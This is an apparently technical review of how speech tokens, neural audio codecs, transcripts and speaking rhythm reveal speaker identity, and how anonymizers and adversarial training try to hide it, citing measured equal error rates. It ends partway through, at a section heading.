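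HuBERT and WavLM take audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which covers frequencies up to 8 kHz. Their input therefore contains everything the listeners needed to recognise a voice.

Speakers can also be identified when they change how they speak. A classifier trained without recordings of a given emotion still identified which of 91 actors was speaking in 89.2% of recordings of that emotion. Accuracy was lowest for anger, at 75.4%. Singing was harder still, and a classifier trained on the ordinary speech of 100 people identified the singer in only 23.7% of sung segments. Sounds made without vocal-fold vibration, such as "s" and "f", have no pitch, but they were enough on their own for 70.9% accuracy.

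### How the choice of layer affects the voice

A self-supervised model processes sound in successive layers, and the developer chooses which to cluster. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* averages each layer's features over an utterance and trains a classifier to identify the speaker from them. With 20 Mandarin speakers, classification was most accurate using an early layer in all four models tested.

| Model | Best layer | Final layer | Best layer, eight components |
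|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.8% (layer 1) | 94.8% (layer 12) | 85.3% |
| HuBERT | 99.5% (layer 5) | 95.3% (layer 12) | 69.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 99.3% (layer 1) | 95.0% (layer 12) | 82.2% |
| Whisper | 97.5% (layer 3) | 92.0% (layer 6) | 74.5% |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. With WavLM, eight numbers per utterance were enough to identify which of 20 speakers was talking 85.3% of the time, and 16 numbers raised this to 98.3%. The voice therefore accounts for much of the variation between averaged features. This may not hold for single frames, because averaging cancelled most of the variation due to the words.

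The difference between early and late layers looks small here because 20 speakers are easy to tell apart. With 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy was 96.5 to 97.7% in its first five layers but only about 76% in its last four. When the researchers kept just 32 components, accuracy was still 95.8% in the earliest layer but 62.7% in the last. Yeh and Tang saw the same trend in verification, where the EER was 4.4% on HuBERT's fourth layer and 6.5% on its ninth.

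Developers usually cluster later layers because these match phones best. Wagner and colleagues, for example, used the ninth layer of HuBERT and the twelfth of WavLM as baselines. This choice also reduces speaker information, but leaves enough to recognise three in four people in a group of 98.

### How codebook size and depth affect the voice

Clustering these features with different numbers of centres shows how much of the voice the tokens retain. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* trains a classifier to identify the speaker from the token counts of each utterance. The tests use the same 20 Mandarin speakers, so chance accuracy is again 5% if every speaker contributes equally.

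| HuBERT layer | 50 centres | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 68.5% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 43.0% | 57.8% | 75.3% | 87.3% | 96.2% |
| 12 | 40.7% | 57.2% | 68.3% | 74.2% | 84.2% |

Adding centres raised the accuracy in every layer tested. In layer 12, it more than doubled between 50 and 1,000 centres, although each token grew only from 6 to 10 bits. This is consistent with k-means separating the sounds first and then their voice-dependent variants. Codebook size mattered more than the choice of layer. For example, layer 12 with 200 centres leaked more speaker information than layer 1 with 50.

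By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 40.7% among 20 speakers means that the counts revealed at least 0.83 of the 4.32 bits needed to identify a speaker, and an accuracy of 84.2% means they revealed at least 3.0 bits. The 0.83 bits is less than the 1.06 bits for PairAlign's baseline, although the attack on that baseline was only 20.2% accurate among 462 speakers.

The same method gave different results for EnCodec's RVQ codebooks. Using counts from the first codebook, it identified the speaker 53.5% of the time. Adding the second codebook raised accuracy to 63.7%, and adding the third raised it to 68.8%. Accuracy then stayed between 67.0% and 68.8% as the fourth through eighth codebooks were added. Among individual codebooks, the third gave the highest accuracy, at 67.2%, and the eighth gave 36.7%.

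Eight EnCodec codebooks contain all the tokens of the first three, so they hold at least as much information about the speaker. Accuracy still fell slightly with eight, so the classifier must have missed some of that information. The results therefore do not show that HuBERT tokens leak more than EnCodec tokens, or that EnCodec's later codebooks add nothing about the voice.

Separate counts for each codebook cannot show which tokens occurred together. This matters in RVQ because a token from the second codebook corrects the error left by the first, so its effect on the sound depends on which first-codebook token it is paired with. Suppose the first codebook has tokens a and b, and the second has x and y. Anna's speech contains the pairs a-x and b-y equally often, and Ben's contains a-y and b-x equally often. Each token makes up half of its stream for both speakers, so their counts are identical,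 although a single pair is enough to tell them apart. Counting pairs would work in this example, but two EnCodec codebooks of 1,024 entries allow more than a million pairs. The counts also omit the order of tokens over time. The study's results are not presented as a final ranking of codecs, and according to the study, further work should use probes that take the sequence into account.

Such a probe reverses both conclusions. *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens* adds up the codebook vectors at each time step, which recombines each correction with what it corrects, and feeds the sequence of sums to a neural network. During training, the network also learns to match the speaker embeddings that a second network computes from the original audio. This additional training target lowered its EER on EnCodec tokens from 3.38% to 2.25%, almost as low as on the original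 recordings. Codebooks beyond the third mattered a great deal. In a larger experiment, the EER was 9.24% with two codebooks, 3.06% with four, 1.53% with eight and 1.05% with all 32.

The network's design affected the result as much as the training did. ResNet34, a network that looks for patterns among neighbouring frequencies, had an EER of 2.58% on ordinary spectral features but 7.55% on EnCodec tokens. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers in each vector, the network's EER nearly doubled on spectral features but hardly changed on tokens. This suggests that neighbouring numbers in EnCodec's vectors have no special relationship for such a network to use.

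Codecs also preserved the voice better than cluster tokens in other comparisons. In *DASB* (2024), a benchmark that trains networks on many kinds of audio token, tokens from self-supervised features did best on most recognition tasks, but the codec DAC did best on speaker recognition. A fair privacy ranking would also have to compare tokens at the same bit rate, because the 1,024-entry HuBERT tokens for which Yeh and Tang obtained an EER of 21.5% run at 500 bit/s, while the full EnCodec stream runs at 24 kbit/s.

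### Recognising speakers after transmission

The same question arises when a phone or smart speaker sends compressed speech to a server that checks who is talking. A low EER is desirable for this use, but the same test also measures how well an attacker could recognize the speaker. In *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025) compressed the VoxCeleb1 test recordings with EnCodec, DAC and Opus, a conventional codec widely used for internet calls. They then decoded the recordings and ran three existing verification models on them without retraining.

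The table shows their results for one of the models, ECAPA-TDNN, on the standard test of 40 speakers and 37,611 pairs. The third column gives the EERs from *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, which used a network of the same basic design but trained it on the tokens.

| Bit rate | EnCodec, decoded audio | EnCodec, trained on tokens | Opus, decoded audio |
|---|---|---|---|
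| 1.5 kbit/s | 10.29% | 9.24% | 11.75% |
| 3 kbit/s | 4.12% | 3.06% | 11.61% |
| 6 kbit/s | 2.28% | 1.53% | 6.38% |
| 12 kbit/s | 1.72% | 1.15% | 1.44% |
| 24 kbit/s | 1.51% | 1.05% | 1.10% |
| Uncompressed | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.86% |

EnCodec preserved the voice much better than Opus at 3 and 6 kbit/s, and slightly worse at 12 kbit/s and above. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference at low rates to Opus switching to a mode that discards everything above 4 kHz, while EnCodec keeps the whole range. They suggest that at higher rates EnCodec uses its bits to make the sound pleasant rather than to preserve small differences between voices. Opus is designed for 6 kbit/s and above, and its nearly identical results at 1.5 and 3 kbit/s suggest that it was already at its limit.

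The codec's design can matter more than its bit rate. DAC at 8 kbit/s had an EER of 1.39%, slightly lower than EnCodec's at 24 kbit/s. All three verification models lost accuracy at a similar pace as the bit rate fell, and the largest had no advantage at the lowest rates. A harder test, with 1,251 speakers and more confusable pairs, roughly doubled the error rates. EnCodec's EER on this test was 19.46% at 1.5 kbit/s and 3.27% at 24 kbit/s.

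Training on the tokens lowered the EER at every rate, although the two studies also differed in other training details. Thakur and colleagues' models correspond to an ignorant attacker, and the third column is closer to what an informed attacker could achieve.

Some codecs run at far lower rates, and their output can be nearly useless for transcription yet still identify the speaker. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested seven codecs on African-accented English and Nigerian languages, measuring both speaker verification and speech recognition. On conversations, SemantiCodec at 0.31 kbit/s raised the word error rate from 17.3% to 76.2%, but the speaker EER was only 3.6%. FocalCodec at 25 tokens per second kept more of the words, with a word error rate of 39.5%, but less of the voice, with an EER of 6.4%. UniCodec had an EER of 10.2% even at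 6.6 kbit/s, more than 20 times SemantiCodec's rate.

These EERs were computed from only 49 recordings. The number of pairs is about 49 × 49, and many of the error rates are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that each same-speaker pair was a recording and its own compressed copy. If so, the two shared the same words and background noise as well as the same voice, which made the task easier than recognising a person in a new recording.

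The choice of verification model again changed the ranking of the codecs. An older method that models short-term spectra statistically gave one version of WavTokenizer an EER of 2.4%, while ECAPA-TDNN gave 16.1%. For FocalCodec, the older method did worse, with EERs of 14 to 27% against 4 to 11%. Okocha and Grant conclude that the weaker method hides the loss of identity in WavTokenizer and that evaluators should use a strong neural model. For privacy, however, the 2.4% still needs explaining, because something in the decoded sound linked the recordings, either the voice or the shared background.

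### What the individual codebooks contain

Many systems handle the codebooks of an RVQ codec separately, for example by sending or generating the first one and leaving the rest for later. It therefore matters which codebook holds which part of the voice. *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* examines 17 codecs by decoding speech from the first codebook, then from the first two, and so on. Trained classifiers judge the speaker's sex, age group, accent and other traits from each version. The study then compares their decisions with those on the original recording, using Cohen's kappa:

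$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of decisions that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. If 95% agree and 50% would agree by chance, kappa is 0.9. The depth of a trait is the point in the stack where kappa reaches 90% of its value with all codebooks.

On average, sex appeared earliest, followed by fluency (whether the speaker hesitates, stammers or repeats words). Emotion, accent and sounds such as coughing came next, and age group and voice quality needed the most codebooks. Widely spoken varieties of English appeared earlier than Irish or South African English, perhaps because the codecs' training data included more of them. Laughter needed about 20% of the stack, while sneezes and coughs needed 50 to 60%.

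Sending only the first few codebooks would therefore hide age better than sex. In some codecs, the first codebook imitates a self-supervised model and is meant to carry mainly the words. On average, it still preserved more about most speaker traits than the first codebook of other codecs. The two groups of codecs also differ in the number of codebooks and in other ways, so the imitation may not be the cause.

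The measurements depend on the classifiers and decoders as well as on the tokens. A classifier may still recognise the speaker's sex from pitch alone even when the voice no longer sounds like the same person. The depth is the point at which a codec reaches 90% of its own final value, so a codec that preserves a trait badly can also reach it early.

Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, looked for the speaker's identity in codec tokens. They took 720 utterances by 24 speakers, averaged the codebook vectors over each utterance, and plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a two-dimensional plot. For SpeechTokenizer, the first codebook showed hardly any grouping by speaker, the fourth showed clear groups, and the eighth showed looser ones. BigCodec, which has a single large codebook, also showed groups.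 The estimated information shared between SpeechTokenizer's tokens and the speaker was also highest in the fourth codebook.

This supports the idea that SpeechTokenizer's first codebook holds less of the voice than the later ones. But a two-dimensional map may not show everything that a trained network could find. For example, the vectors showed almost no order by pitch on the map, yet when Sadok and colleagues trained a transformer network to predict pitch from the tokens, its average error was only 41% larger with SpeechTokenizer, and 53% larger with BigCodec, than with an ordinary spectrogram. The network could also replace the speaker's identity while keeping the words and pitch, and the resulting speech resembled the target speaker about as closely as the spectrogram version did.

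They found a similar mixture when they checked the words. SpeechTokenizer's first codebook closely matched HuBERT tokens, but its later codebooks also carried information about the words. The same was true of Mimi, a codec designed to prevent this.

### Voice and prosody in Mimi

According to *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), Mimi's content codebook runs in parallel with a stack of seven acoustic codebooks, rather than at the top of a single RVQ stack. Both the content codebook and the acoustic stack start from the encoder's full output. Since the content isn't subtracted from the acoustic stack's input, it is unsurprising that the acoustic codebooks contain phonetic information too.

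In "Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks", Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) measured how much each codebook reduces uncertainty about the current phone. The content codebook removed 84% of the uncertainty, and the acoustic ones removed between 56 and 67%. Randomly shuffled content tokens still appeared to remove 22 to 29%, because a small sample produces some apparent matches by chance.

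Saloev and colleagues also compared speakers reading the same two sentences. To line up the recordings, they kept only those of the most common length, which left 58 speakers for one sentence and 55 for the other. At a given position, the entropy of the content tokens across speakers was 3.79 bits for the first sentence and 4.30 for the second, equivalent to an even choice among about 14 and 20 tokens. They compare these values with the maximum of 11 bits for a codebook of 2,048 entries and conclude that the tokens are fairly consistent. However, 58 speakers can produce at most 58 different tokens at one position, so the entropy cannot exceed 5.9 bits, and measured against that limit the speakers differ considerably.

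It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the voice. People reach each sound at slightly different times, even in recordings of equal length. The surrounding sounds also matter. A typical phone had about six competing tokens, and for 14 of 15 phones the mix of tokens differed significantly between the two sentences. Saloev and colleagues suggest that the tokens may also record details of the speaker, but they did not test this.

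Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, provide more direct evidence. They searched the TIMIT recordings of 630 speakers for tokens that occurred only in men's speech or only in women's. In the first acoustic codebook, 265 of the 858 tokens in use (30.9%) fit this description. The share was 22.1% in the second acoustic codebook, 9.1% in the content codebook, and between 5.7% and 9.5% in the others.

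Some of these tokens are probably exclusive by accident. About 70% of TIMIT's speakers are men, so a token that occurs three times has roughly a one-in-three chance of occurring only in men's speech. But such accidents should be rarest in the first acoustic codebook, where the fewest distinct tokens are used and each occurs more often. Its high share of exclusive tokens is therefore good evidence that this codebook separates male from female voices, and it fits the finding that information about sex appears early in most codecs.

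Ballier and colleagues studied prosody, the melody and timing of speech, by making 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time" with different pitch, duration and pitch movement on the last syllable. A classifier then predicted these settings from each version's Mimi tokens by finding the five most similar examples. It identified the pitch correctly in 15.5% of cases and the pitch movement in 8.1%. With 40 pitch levels, chance accuracy for pitch is about 2.5%. The levels were only 10 Hz apart, and a guess one level off counted as wrong. The classifier also treated any two different tokens as equally dissimilar, even if they represented nearly the same sound. Mimi's tokens may therefore contain more information about pitch than the classifier recovered.

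Duration was much easier to predict, at 92.3%. Ballier and colleagues point out that this may be largely mechanical, since Mimi produces a token every 80 milliseconds and longer syllables take up more tokens. Any fixed-rate tokenizer preserves timing this way, whatever its codebooks contain.

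## Identity carried by timing, pronunciation and choice of words

Speech tokens could still identify the speaker even if the tokenizer removed all timbre, the sound quality that distinguishes one voice from another. Tokens that preserve the words also preserve the speaker's vocabulary, and tokens at a fixed rate preserve how long each sound lasted. Tokens that record pronunciation in detail also preserve the accent. To find out how much the words alone reveal about the speaker, researchers need speech that retains nothing of the original voice.

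### Speech transcribed and spoken again

Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in Librispeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, made such speech by transcribing recordings with Whisper and synthesizing the transcripts in other voices. A transcript contains no timbre, melody or timing, so the new audio can't contain the original speaker's. An attacker who still recognises the speaker must be relying on the words, or on mistakes that Whisper makes more often with some people than with others. Transcribing and resynthesizing is therefore a useful reference anonymizer, because it removes about as much of the voice as any system can while keeping the words.

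In a test on LibriSpeech, an informed attacker trained a speaker-recognition network on re-spoken audio from other readers, then compared new utterances with 20 known ones from each speaker. The equal error rate was 0.4% on the original recordings and 34.8% on the re-spoken ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

An earlier test suggested that this method was nearly perfect. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024), in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, reported EERs of 47.5% for women and 48.8% for men with a similar system. Franzreb and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their larger recognition network, although the two tests also used different synthesizers.

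The EER varied widely between readers. It was 33.5% for reader 908 but only 7.9% for reader 3570. To see whether the books were responsible, Franzreb and colleagues converted the transcripts into phones and calculated how often each of 39 phones occurred in each reader's text. The more a reader's mix of phones differed from everyone else's, the lower that reader's EER tended to be. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.59, so differences in phone mix account for about a third of the variation in EER. Reader 3570, who had the most distinctive mix, was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, published in 1899.

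They then gave the attacker only the phones and their durations, in a table with one row for each possible phone and one column for each phone spoken:

$$R_{i,t}=\begin{cases}d_t & \text{if the phone at position } t \text{ is number } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here d_t is the duration of the phone at position t. If someone says "see" with an "s" lasting six frames and an "ee" lasting nine, the first column has a 6 in the row for "s" and the second has a 9 in the row for "ee". Setting every duration to 1 leaves only the order of the phones. Franzreb and colleagues repeated all these tests on EdAcc, a collection of conversations between people with many accents.

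| What the attacker receives | LibriSpeech, original | LibriSpeech, re-spoken | EdAcc, original | EdAcc, re-spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0.4% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 45.9% |
| Phones and durations | 23.7% | 34.5% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Phones only | 30.4% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.5% |

On the original LibriSpeech recordings, the phone sequence alone gave an EER of 30.4%, and adding the speaker's real durations lowered it to 23.7%. In resynthesized audio, the durations come from the synthesizer, and adding them made the attack slightly worse. The phone sequence alone gave similar EERs before and after resynthesis (30.4% and 32.3%), as one would expect if the identifying information is in the text.

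*You Are What You Say* (Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result without audio. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict whether two LibriSpeech texts had the same reader. The average EER was 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men, but 10 of the 58 readers in their two test sets had EERs below 20%. Reader 3570 was again among the easiest to recognise, at 4.1%. BERT recognised another reader, with an EER of 1.6%, by religious words such as "church", "Vatican" and "heretics".

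### Two consequences for privacy tests

LibriSpeech exaggerates how much anonymized speech reveals about a speaker's identity, because its speakers read from books instead of choosing their own words. Reader 3570 was identifiable from sentences Thorstein Veblen wrote, and may not use such distinctive vocabulary in conversation. The VoicePrivacy contests use LibriSpeech, so testers can mistake a leak that comes from the books' wording for a flaw in the anonymizer.

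On EdAcc, re-spoken audio gave EERs of 45 to 48.5%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding EdAcc conversations to the attacker's training data lowered the EER for spectrograms from 45.9% to 43.3%, so conversational speech still reveals some of the speaker's identity. The phone-based results may underestimate how much, because the phone recogniser was trained on audiobooks and probably makes more mistakes on accented conversation.

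The second consequence applies to every content token. Suppose that X is the speaker, T the token stream and W the transcript. If a program can work out W from T, then

$$I(X;T)\ge I(X;W)$$

An attacker can always transcribe the tokens and use only the words, so the tokens must reveal at least as much about the speaker as the words do. Even with the voice removed, the best attacker's EER on the tokens can't be higher than on the text. For the attackers above, that limit is about 32% on LibriSpeech and 43% on EdAcc, and a better attack on the text would lower it.

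### Recognising people by their words

The limit also falls when the attacker has more speech. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, studied telephone calls between strangers who discussed an assigned topic for up to ten minutes. They compared pairs of transcripts, each covering one person's side of a call and about 1,400 words long, using features such as word frequencies, grammar and sentence length. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a same-speaker pair looks more alike than a different-speaker pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

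Their method scored 0.86 when they chose pairs of calls without regard to topic. It still scored 0.83 when same-speaker pairs came from calls on different topics and different-speaker pairs came from calls on the same topic. Useful cues included "um", "er", "like", "mhm" and laughter, which speakers rarely plan and which have little to do with the topic.

In a test meant to be harder, different-speaker pairs came from the two sides of a single call, but the classifier's score rose to as much as 0.89 because it had learned to rely on topic. Same-speaker pairs always covered different topics, so the classifier treated a large difference in words such as "family" or "computer" as evidence that the speaker was the same. A simpler method that relied on four-letter sequences fell from 0.76 to 0.63 and then to 0.42, worse than guessing, over the three tests. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish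 Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) had also found that performance dropped markedly under stricter topic control. The 0.83 is therefore the most informative of the three scores, although topic may have influenced it too.

Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, transcribed and resynthesized the same kind of calls. This defeated an attacker who listened to the voice, but an attacker who read the new transcripts did better with every additional utterance. The researchers propose having a language model rewrite about 16 utterances at a time before synthesis, changing the style and replacing names and other personal details. This brought the text attack close to chance.

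Rewriting gets past the limit only because it changes the original words. On one measure of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1, the rewritten calls scored between 0.65 and 0.70. GPT-5 also shortened the average utterance from 9.4 words to 5.6. The attacker had not trained on rewritten speech, and one that had might do better.

### Timing

Anyone with a stream of fixed-rate tokens can measure the speaker's rhythm. At 50 tokens per second, four identical tokens in a row represent a sound of about 80 milliseconds. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) uses such durations to compare speakers without a transcript. It sorts HuBERT tokens into phone-like groups and compares how long the sounds in each group last.

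In their 2024 study, Tomashenko and colleagues measured how well durations identify people. They calculated each speaker's mean duration for every phone. If these means are a₁ to a_N for one speaker and b₁ to b_N for another, the distance between the two speakers is

$$D(a,b)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\min(a_k,b_k)}{\max(a_k,b_k)}$$

For each phone, the formula divides the shorter mean by the longer one. If Anna's "s" lasts 100 milliseconds on average and Ben's lasts 125, the ratio for that phone is 0.8. If the ratio is 0.8 for every phone, the distance between Anna and Ben is 0.2.

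This attack had an EER of about 39% with one LibriSpeech utterance on each side of the comparison, 13.6% with ten and 2.5% with 60. Speaking rate alone gave 11.8% with 60 utterances. Adjusting every speaker to the same average rate still left an EER of 3.8%, so an anonymizer can't hide the cue only by speeding up or slowing down the whole recording.

The attack also worked on anonymized speech. Its EER was 7.0% with 60 utterances against a system that replaced the voice but kept the phone durations. It was 26.3% against transcribed and resynthesized speech, even though none of the original timing was left. Tomashenko and colleagues suspected that the books influenced the durations, and the later work on LibriSpeech vocabulary makes this more plausible.

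A trained network needs much less speech. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2025) trained a network on the full sequence of phones and their durations. The EER was 24.2% with one utterance on each side and 1.8% with eight. Without retraining, the same network reached 3.9% with eight utterances on anonymized speech that kept its timing. These figures reflect the phones as well as their timing, and the order of the phones is a strong clue to the speaker in LibriSpeech.

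Timing is a weaker cue outside audiobooks. In *Rhythm Features for Speaker Identification*, Mehlman, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained a network on transcripts in which each letter is repeated for as long as its sound lasts. The network identified the speaker of 39.0% of utterances from 1,166 LibriSpeech readers, but only 3.3% from 1,251 celebrities in VoxCeleb1. Chance is about 0.1% for both. They suggest that people's rhythm varies with mood, audience and subject. They let the network compare only nearby letters so that it would not recognise whole words, but it may still have picked up some of each book's vocabulary.

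### Changing the voice and the timing together

If timing identifies people, an anonymizer has to replace it along with the voice. *Private kNN-VC* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025) builds on a voice converter that replaces each WavLM vector with the average of the four most similar vectors from another speaker. This changes the timbre but not the timing, and an informed attacker had an EER of 10.4%. Replacing the phone durations with predicted ones raised the EER to 22.5%.

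Limiting the new voice to 32 variants of each phone, while keeping the original durations, also gave an EER of 22.5%, and eight variants gave 49.6%. The 49.6% was misleadingly high because the system had used different sets of new voices for women's and men's recordings, which confused the attacker. When the system chose among all 100 voices at random, the EER with eight variants fell to 18.3%. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) finds that the attacker's network had learned more about the new voices than about the original speakers.

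The system in *Joint Timbral and Non-Timbral Speaker Anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same two changes using cluster tokens. It converts speech into HuBERT tokens from a codebook of 200 and deletes immediate repeats, so that 20, 20, 20, 11, 25, 25 becomes 20, 11, 25. A network trained on many speakers then predicts a new duration for each token, and the system repeats the token to match. A synthesizer turns the resulting sequence into speech using the speaker embedding of a randomly chosen person.

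Bakari and colleagues tested the system with two attackers. One uses the standard VoicePrivacy recognition network, which relies mainly on timbre. The other uses a WavLM network designed to respond to rhythm, intonation and speaking style instead. Using both helps show which kind of information remains. In every row of the table except the first, both attackers were retrained on anonymized speech.

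| Speech | EER, timbral attacker | EER, non-timbral attacker | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Voice converter, original timing | 11.0% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Private kNN-VC | 27.9% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| VoicePrivacy baseline B5, original timing | 34.3% | 23.2% | 4.4% |
| New system, original timing | 35.9% | 22.6% | 4.5% |
| New system, predicted timing | 34.8% | 24.6% | 7.4% |

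The new system protected speakers better than Private kNN-VC against both attackers and scored higher on automatic ratings of naturalness. The benefit of changing the timing is less clear. Against non-timbral attackers that had not retrained, changing the timing raised the EER by 7 to 9 percentage points, which Bakari and colleagues present as a main result. Against the retrained attacker, it added only two points, while the WER rose from 4.5% to 7.4%. The baseline B5, which does not change durations, did nearly as well with fewer word errors.

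The choice of speaker embedding explains part of this. The version in the table guides the synthesizer with an embedding designed to capture speaking style. With an ordinary speaker embedding, using predicted timing raised the non-timbral EER from 11.5% to 20.5%.

All these results come from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read speech. Bakari and colleagues expect cues other than timbre to reveal more about identity in spontaneous speech, but the results of Mehlman and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for rhythm.

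### Accent

A speaker's accent affects which sounds make up a word. Scottish speakers usually pronounce the "r" in "first", for example, and speakers from southern England don't. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation*, tested whether tokens preserve such differences. They took the same word spoken by three people, two of whom shared an accent, and checked whether the versions with the shared accent were closer to each other than to the third.

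The choice of layer had the most effect on how much accent remained. In HuBERT, accent was strongest in the early to middle layers, and the later layers that developers usually cluster had lost most of it. Training a model to transcribe speech also removed much of the accent, since a word like "first" is spelled the same however it is pronounced. Shrinking the codebook did little to separate accent from the words and the voice, which contradicts the claim made for Vevo, a speech generator, that a codebook of 32 entries keeps only the words.

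Even a transcript can hint at where someone comes from. When Franzreb and colleagues grouped the re-spoken EdAcc conversations by accent, Irish, American and Jamaican speakers had EERs of around 42% when compared with everyone, and above 47% when compared only with people who shared their accent. Their words seem to have identified their accent group more than the individual speaker, although some of the groups may have had as few as three members.

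### How inferred traits combine

Someone's community, age, sex and profession together might identify them, even though community alone does not. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, studied such profiles for 72 celebrities. They used two categories for gender, three for age, 29 for accent (based on nationality) and six for profession, which allow 1,044 combinations. For each person they counted k, the number of people in the group with the same profile, including that person, so someone with k = 1 has a unique profile.

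With their true profiles, 38.9% of the celebrities were unique and 65.3% had a k below five. Rahman and colleagues then trained classifiers to infer the four traits from speaker embeddings, using several hundred utterances per person. The classifiers were right about gender for 99% of people, age for 83%, accent for 75% and profession for 60%. With the inferred profiles, the share of celebrities who were unique fell to 31.9%, but the share with a k below five rose slightly, to 68.1%.

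A classifier's mistakes don't necessarily protect the speaker, because it may make the same one every time. If it always wrongly labels a speaker Australian, that label still helps to link his recordings. Rahman and colleagues tested this by inferring a profile from one utterance and looking for a matching profile among those of the 72 celebrities, choosing at random if several matched. They identified 33% of speakers when they had also inferred the reference profiles from speech and 28% when they used the true ones, compared with 1.4% expected by chance.

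They repeated the attack on speech from four anonymizers without retraining the classifiers. They still identified 18 to 29% of speakers using inferred reference profiles. They report success rates of up to 42% using true profiles, but two of these figures are hard to reconcile with the classifiers' accuracy. An exact match requires all four traits to be right, yet the reported success rate for one anonymizer is 38%, even though the classifier got the profession right for only 26% of speakers.

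These success rates would be far lower in a large population. Even if all 1,044 profiles were equally common, each would fit about 960 people in a city of a million. To single out one resident, an attacker would need further clues, such as the person's employer or the names they mention. People with a rare combination of traits are at greater risk, because their profile alone may leave only a few candidates.

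## Training an encoder against a speaker classifier

An encoder usually keeps information about the voice unless its training penalises this. Adversarial training adds such a penalty by training a second network to identify the speaker from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to produce output on which that network fails. Developers use the method in anonymizers, room sensors and codecs such as the one by Tura-Vecino and colleagues. It often makes speakers harder to recognise, but by much less than the second network's failure suggests.

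### Gradient reversal step by step

Most versions use gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced for image recognition in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They wanted a network trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated house numbers, to work on another, such as photographs of real ones. They trained the network to read the digits while preventing a second classifier from telling the two kinds of image apart. In speech privacy, the second classifier tries to tell speakers apart instead.

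The method uses three networks. The encoder turns audio into features. The task head uses the features for any task they should still support, such as transcription. The speaker classifier, or adversary, uses the same features to predict which of the training speakers is talking.

Training tries to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are. The speaker classifier's loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right speaker. The loss is 0 when the classifier is certain and right, 0.69 when p is 50%, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The two sides then have opposing aims:

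$$\text{speaker classifier:}\quad \min_{\theta_s}\; L_{\text{spk}}(\theta_e,\theta_s)$$

$$\text{encoder and task head:}\quad \min_{\theta_e,\theta_t}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta_e,\theta_t)-\lambda L_{\text{spk}}(\theta_e,\theta_s)$$

Here θ_e, θ_t and θ_s are the weights of the encoder, task head and speaker classifier, and λ sets how much hiding the speaker counts relative to the task. Each round of training has four steps:

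1. The encoder turns a batch of recordings into features, from which the other two networks make their predictions.
2. The training program calculates both losses and their gradients, which show how each loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
3. The task head and the speaker classifier adjust their weights to lower their own losses.
4. The gradient of the speaker loss travels back towards the encoder through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. The encoder adds the result to the gradient of the task loss and adjusts its own weights.

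With a step size of μ, the encoder's update is

$$\theta_e\leftarrow\theta_e-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_e}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{spk}}}{\partial\theta_e}\right)$$

The reversal layer has no weights and passes the features forward unchanged. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes it as a "pseudo-function", because no function can return its input unchanged and also have a negative slope.

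Suppose that raising one encoder weight by 0.01 would lower the task loss by 0.003 and the speaker loss by 0.005. The change would help the task but also the speaker classifier. With λ at 0.2, the encoder's combined loss would fall by 0.002, so training raises the weight. With λ at 1, it would rise by 0.002, so training lowers the weight, which increases the task loss.

Early in training, the speaker classifier has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ gradually, where p is now the fraction of training completed:

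$$\lambda(p)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

### How an encoder can fool one classifier and not the next

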